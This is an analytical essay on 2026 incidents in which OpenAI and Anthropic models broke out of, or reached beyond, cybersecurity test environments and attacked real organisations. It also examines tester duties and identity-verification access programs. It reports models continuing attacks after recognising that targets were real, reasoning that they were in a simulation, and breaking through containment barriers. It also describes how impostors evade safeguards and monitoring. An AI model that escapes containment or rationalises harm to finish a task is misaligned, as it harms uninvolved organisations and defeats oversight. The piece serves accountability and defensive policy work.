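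*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He was surely right, since OpenAI had nothing to gain from stealing test answers that would spoil its own measurement. But Delangue could reach this view quickly because he knew who OpenAI was and what it had been testing. He could not have inferred it from the intrusion alone. An unknown student whose agent left the same traces would probably have had a much harder time persuading anyone that it was an accident.

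OpenAI also took longer to explain what had happened than to admit it. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI issued a seven-point update and promised more in the coming weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was under considerable pressure, including from security researchers, to share what it had learned. OpenAI did arrange for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

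### The break-ins that Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. It found transcripts suggesting that Claude models had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the victims on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

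All three involved exercises that the security company Irregular had helped run. Each exercise told Claude to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Unlike OpenAI's models, these models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out.

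In the most serious incident, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking login details and reaching a database that held several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, the model had written that such an upload would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

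In the third incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better, but it admits that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

The incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a person reading a random sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed them. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without the review.

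In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic had notified everyone affected by September 9, but the victim of the January incident had gone at least six months without a warning.

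Both companies also changed their explanations, and the later accounts are more credible partly because they are less flattering. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI first treated an intrusion mainly as a security problem. In September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributed the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

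### What care requires of someone who directs an agent

A person testing by hand can minimize harm at each step by looking at what she has found before deciding whether to go on. If she directs an agent instead, she must make many of those decisions in advance, because the agent may do the damage before she reads its log.

A tester must first confirm that the limits on the agent work. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access but did not check whether this was true. The false statement may have made matters worse, since it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as simulated. An engineer might have found the mistake in a minute by trying to open an outside website from the test machine before the exercise.

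The instructions should also list the systems the agent may touch. Anthropic's instructions didn't limit where Claude could look, and the company thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A barrier is still needed, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real.

OpenAI took more care than Anthropic to isolate its models, but they got through the barrier it had set up. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could break into systems, and it had removed the safeguards that might have restrained them. Anyone who runs such a test should expect the agent to use its hacking skills on the barrier that contains it, and should have a second barrier and someone who watches the log and can stop the run. These precautions may slow research, as OpenAI's tighter controls did after the incident.

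After the test, the tester should search the logs for contact with outside systems and warn anyone the agent may have harmed. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and wrote to the victims on Monday. That is fast for a large company, but Belgium gives a lone researcher only 24 hours to send a first notice of a flaw.

Hiring a contractor shouldn't let anyone escape these duties. Irregular ran the environment in which the Claude models went astray, and Anthropic supplied the models and the instructions, so each could have assumed that the other had checked the connection. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone." That is a sensible rule for whoever launches an agent, even if the contractor must also answer for its own mistakes. By the same rule, if Cathedral's agents chose to enter a vendor's system, Cathedral is responsible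 for having let them.

Criminal law may barely apply to such accidents, since no one at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have known that the models were entering real companies' systems. The victims might still sue for negligence. The companies' defense will be weaker if another model escapes, because nobody running such a test after July 2026 can call an escape unforeseeable. A rule that made people test in person, like the one reportedly planned in Britain, would prevent these accidents, but only by forbidding tests of what agents can do alone.

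Governments make these mistakes too. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. In that case, according to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Motive, care, candor and harm

| Test | Motive | Care | Candor | Harm |
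|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | Security research, with publicity and customers to gain | Disputed | It reported the flaws, but Anthropic says it left out some of its activity | Exposure of some business data, with no sign that anyone else used the flaws |
| Amazon | Mixed interests, as an investor, partner and potential rival | No known damage from the test itself | The finding reached the government | The loss of two models for 19 days |
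| OpenAI | Measuring its models' abilities | An isolated environment that failed, with other safeguards off | It admitted its role after the victim had announced the attack | A serious break-in at Hugging Face and access to accounts elsewhere |
| Anthropic | Measuring its models' abilities | No check that the environment was isolated | It searched its records and told victims who had noticed nothing | Break-ins at several organizations, with theft of login details |

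OpenAI and Anthropic had the purest motives but did the most direct damage. They wanted nothing from the organizations their models entered. Cathedral stood to gain customers from its break-in, but nobody has shown that it harmed anyone's systems. Anyone who inferred motive from damage would have treated the AI companies as the worst offenders.

Candor is just as unreliable a sign of how careful a company was. Anthropic took fewer isolation precautions than OpenAI but was more forthcoming with victims, who had no other way of learning what had happened. It deserves credit for that, though it began looking only after OpenAI's admission. Its openness makes its account of the incidents more believable, but didn't make the original test safer.

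The Amazon finding caused harm in a different way, through the government's response. The models would have been unavailable for 19 days even if Amazon's researchers had tested with perfect care and honesty. It is unfair to blame a tester for a decision that officials made, unless she exaggerated the danger to get it.

It makes sense to attach different consequences to different failures. A careless tester should help pay for the damage, however good her intentions, and a tester who conceals part of what she did should no longer be presumed to have done the rest honestly. Testers who report promptly and completely should be treated more leniently. Otherwise, a company that finds in its logs an old break-in that the victim never noticed has a strong reason to keep quiet.

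## Identity checks for access to models with hacking skills

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax their safeguards against hacking only for people and organizations whose identity they have checked. The companies decide this before the work starts, so they have no logs to judge it by, whereas investigators of the 2026 break-ins could read logs of what the testers' agents had done. The checks give the companies someone to hold responsible, but they reveal little about what that person intends, and they exclude some honest researchers.

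OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code." The user may own the code and want to repair it, or he may have stolen it and want to attack the company that runs it. The model receives only the request and whatever the user says about himself. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group posed as employees of legitimate security firms to get Claude's help in attacking about 30 organizations, and broke into a few of them.

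Anyone can type a false job title into a chatbot, so companies have begun to ask for evidence that is harder to fake. Honest people have a strong reason to provide it, because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work," according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). If a defender fails the check, Claude can still review her code, but it probably won't help her prove that an attack on it would succeed.

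### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Trusted Access. Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program in October. Both programs have a lower tier that individuals can join and higher tiers for organizations that do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

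| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response | Individuals and organizations | An identity check for individuals, or a review of the organization |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research | Organizations | A review of the organization and its planned work |
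| Anthropic's Defense Access | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID, business details for organizations, and a description of the work |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Penetration testing and building tools for attack | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Proof of the team's experience, and background checks |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a joint review with the U.S. government |

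OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan and protect their accounts with a physical security key, a small device needed to log in. Besides identity, it considers the planned work, the risks and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." That last factor favors people with an established reputation and is hard to reconcile with the "clear, objective criteria" the company promised in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

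Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts recognized professional accreditation, which the British plan would make compulsory, as one of several ways for a testing firm to qualify for Red Team Access. A firm can also qualify through full membership in an international forum of security teams or recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A small firm with none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and provides a client reference or a redacted document from recent work.

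Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Even these may come much sooner than decisions from the Irish regulator that vets researchers under the Digital Services Act.

Approved users accept closer monitoring. Anthropic normally stores their data to look for misuse, and its staff review activity that its software flags. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this surveillance as something specialists accept in return for fewer filters. Some organizations are already exempt from data storage and can stay exempt for their internal work, so Anthropic may see less of their activity than of an independent researcher's.

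Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Offering the model to customers without separate approval is also grounds for removal. OpenAI's contract for organizations, written under the program's earlier name, treats false information in an application as a serious breach and lets OpenAI suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety or security.

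Honest users can lose access too. After OpenAI found an error in its verification process, it removed the affected people from Daybreak Blue, apologized, and asked them to apply again, without promising to readmit them. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so someone OpenAI refuses may never learn whether the company distrusts her or misread her passport.

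Neither program clearly allows users to probe the model itself. Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, which by default excludes OpenAI's models. Anthropic relaxes only its safeguards against hacking, and its usage policy still applies in full. A verified researcher could have Claude attack her client's network but risk losing her account if she tried to jailbreak Claude.

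### Project Glasswing and its sharing rules

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. About 150 more organizations followed in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose partners mainly by how many people depended on their software. This is a status test, but it is better justified than most because these organizations had the most to repair.

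The early agreements required partners to keep their findings confidential. Techzine quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the partners had asked for this because they feared becoming targets. Their concern was reasonable, but secrecy left others exposed. If a bank found a flaw in a free program that hospitals also used, the hospitals needed to know. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others."

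In May Anthropic changed the agreements. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says that partners may now report vulnerabilities to other companies' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, if they follow responsible disclosure practices. Quartz (2026) reports that the new terms also let partners disclose their involvement.

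The change brought Glasswing closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure for flaws that partners find using Mythos. Reports of the change don't mention flaws in Mythos itself, so a partner that found a way around the model's remaining safeguards would need to check its contract before publishing.

Glasswing's results suggest that refusing honest organizations can do harm. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that about 200 partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, an average of roughly 645 each. The figures come from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, and the flaws they found have not necessarily been fixed. Still, organizations outside the program had to look for their own flaws with weaker tools.

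### Programs for biologists

OpenAI runs similar programs for biology, but they are for institutions. Organizations can request to use its main models for legitimate research by describing themselves and their planned work through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. *Request access* offers GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model for the life sciences, to eligible institutions engaged in legitimate scientific research. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers select institutions that already have a service agreement, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic keeps its biological safeguards in place even for users approved for its cyber program.

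Relying on institutions makes more sense in biology than in security, because a laboratory has freezers, equipment and safety staff to inspect, while a skilled hacker may need only a laptop. But an institution's name proves little if the institution itself is the danger. Biopreparat's scientists could have shown genuine identity cards, and those who didn't know its real purpose could have honestly described their work as defensive.

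### A screening example with invented numbers

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program and 100 of them are impostors. The check refuses 90% of the impostors and 5% of the honest applicants.

| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Impostors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The check approves 95% of honest applicants, but because honest applicants outnumber impostors 99 to 1, about 85% of the people it refuses are honest. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and it would be unfair for a company to ban everyone it refuses or pass their names to competitors.

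Whether the identity check is worthwhile depends on how much damage each impostor would do. Compared with admitting everyone, the check turns away 5.5 honest people for each impostor it stops. If each of those honest people loses $2,000 worth of work, the check is better than admitting everyone when the average impostor would do more than $11,000 in damage. The program gives honest users about $18.8 million in benefits and lets in 10 impostors, so it is better than admitting nobody as long as each impostor does less than about $1.9 million in damage.

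A stricter check that refused 99% of impostors and 30% of honest applicants would admit only one impostor but turn away 2,970 honest people. It would stop nine more impostors while refusing 2,475 more honest applicants, or 275 for each extra impostor stopped. That is worthwhile if each impostor would do more than $550,000 in damage. If each would do more than about $13.9 million, the company should admit nobody.

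| Average damage by one impostor | Best of the four choices |
|---|---|
| Less than $11,000 | Admit everyone |
| $11,000 to $550,000 | The lenient check |
| $550,000 to about $13.9 million | The strict check |
| More than about $13.9 million | Admit nobody |

This is a good argument for tiered checks. A model that explains how a piece of malware works may need only a light check, while one that can shut down a power grid needs a strict one. The harm from refusing people also varies, because a grid operator that can't find its own weaknesses may lose far more than $2,000. That can justify giving a dangerous model to a few operators even when nobody else should have it.

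Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the share of impostors, which no company knows. If only 10 of the 10,000 were impostors, the lenient check would refuse about 500 honest people to stop nine impostors. It would then be worthwhile only if each impostor could do more than $111,000 in damage.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If everyone refused by the lenient check reapplied once with the same odds, only about 25 honest people would remain without access, but the number of impostors admitted would rise from 10 to 19. In practice, an honest researcher who lacks a certificate will probably fail again for the same reason, while an impostor can improve his forged documents.

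### What a verified identity proves

A verified identity gives the company and the police someone to hold to account. OpenAI's contract makes an approved organization responsible for everything anyone does with its login details, and requires it to cover third-party claims if that use breaks the program's terms. This accountability should deter a professional with a career to lose, but it does much less to deter a foreign intelligence officer, who can recruit a real person to apply and may never face a court.

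An identity check doesn't prove what a person intends or that the same person will keep using the account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse." Three older cases from outside these programs show how an impostor might get past such checks.

The simplest way around an identity check is to steal an account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen API keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service, get around the safeguards and sell access to others. An API key works like a password for a program, so whoever holds it looks like the customer. OpenAI's physical security keys make individual accounts harder to steal. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will ban long-lived keys in that tier. These rules are among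 the most useful in either program because they protect honest users as well as the company and don't require anyone to judge character.

A criminal group can also create a company. In 2018 American prosecutors said that FIN7, which stole payment card data from restaurants and other businesses, had used a sham security firm called Combi Security to recruit hackers. The firm's website offered penetration testing and listed some of the group's victims as clients. A firm like that could wait a year, publish a description of its services, hire certified testers who believed their employer was genuine, and use AI to write a convincing redacted report. A client reference is better evidence if the reviewer finds the client's phone number independently and calls. Credit for discovering a flaw proves skill, but a criminal can earn it too.

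Insiders are the hardest to catch because their credentials are real. In December 2025 two men who had worked in cybersecurity, one as an incident response manager and the other as a ransomware negotiator, pleaded guilty in a conspiracy to attack American companies with ransomware, for which one victim had paid about $1.2 million. Verified access programs exist to support people in jobs like theirs. A background check can reveal an old conviction but not a first crime. Anthropic's limits on the number of users in its higher tiers help somewhat, since a manager can watch 25 people more easily than 2,500. Investigators eventually identified the two men, so accountability had some value, but their victims had already been harmed.

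### Who is left out

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it can't approve people elsewhere, however good their record. Anthropic's Glasswing is more international than its list of launch partners suggests. Its June expansion covered organizations in more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access. But the U.S. government now helps to vet every member of the top tier. Access for a Brazilian grid operator's testers, for example, therefore depends partly on the U.S. government's judgment of them, and the June export controls showed that it can also withdraw access to the models.

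Employment matters most at the higher tiers. An individual normally can't join Daybreak Red, and OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, for anyone outside the program. Anthropic treats independent researchers better by giving them its Mythos models under Defense Access and counting their bug bounty work as a permitted use. But a freelancer must apply through a company to do penetration testing, and a company with no recognized credential of its own needs a second certified tester. The American charging policy doesn't require an employer.

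People who need anonymity may be unable to get access. Suppose a researcher in an authoritarian country studies the spyware her government uses against journalists, and publishes under a pseudonym. Anthropic requires the name on her evidence to match the name it verifies, so she can't use her published work without revealing who wrote it. She would also have to trust the company to protect her passport details and prompts from hackers and governments. A trusted human rights organization could check her identity and record, then tell the company only that she had passed. The organization would have to be willing to take responsibility if she abused the access.

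### Judging patterns of use

A company can rely less on who users are if it monitors what they do. Monitoring can detect a stolen account or a corrupt insider, and in principle it doesn't exclude anyone for lacking an employer or the right passport. Anthropic says it eventually detected the group that posed as security staff in 2025 because the attack was sustained, and that it then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. But the group had already broken into several organizations, so monitoring limited the damage without preventing it.

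Monitoring is also least reliable for the people these programs serve. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's program to the checks banks run on their customers. A bank learns a customer's normal activity so that it can notice anything unusual. But a penetration tester normally behaves like a criminal, and Helton complains that the program flags people for potentially malicious actions. Anthropic warns that the model may still refuse permitted work from approved users.

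Checking testers' activity against the system owners' permission would help. Anthropic already asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It could also have testers list their targets, then ask each owner to confirm by placing a code on its website, as site owners already do for search engines. An honest tester working under a contract could get this confirmation in minutes, while an impostor would struggle to get it from his victim. Software could then flag any attack on a system that wasn't on the list, including attacks by an honest tester's agent that had reached the wrong network by mistake.

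This wouldn't work for someone who downloads a program and looks for flaws on her own computer, because there is no outside target to confirm. Her activity would look the same as a criminal's until she reported a flaw or the criminal exploited one. The company could instead ask verified users to show later what they did with the serious flaws they found, using a vendor's acknowledgment or a client's confirmation that the work was confidential. Someone who had found 50 serious flaws in a year and couldn't show that he had told anyone about them would deserve a closer look, even if the company had verified his identity.
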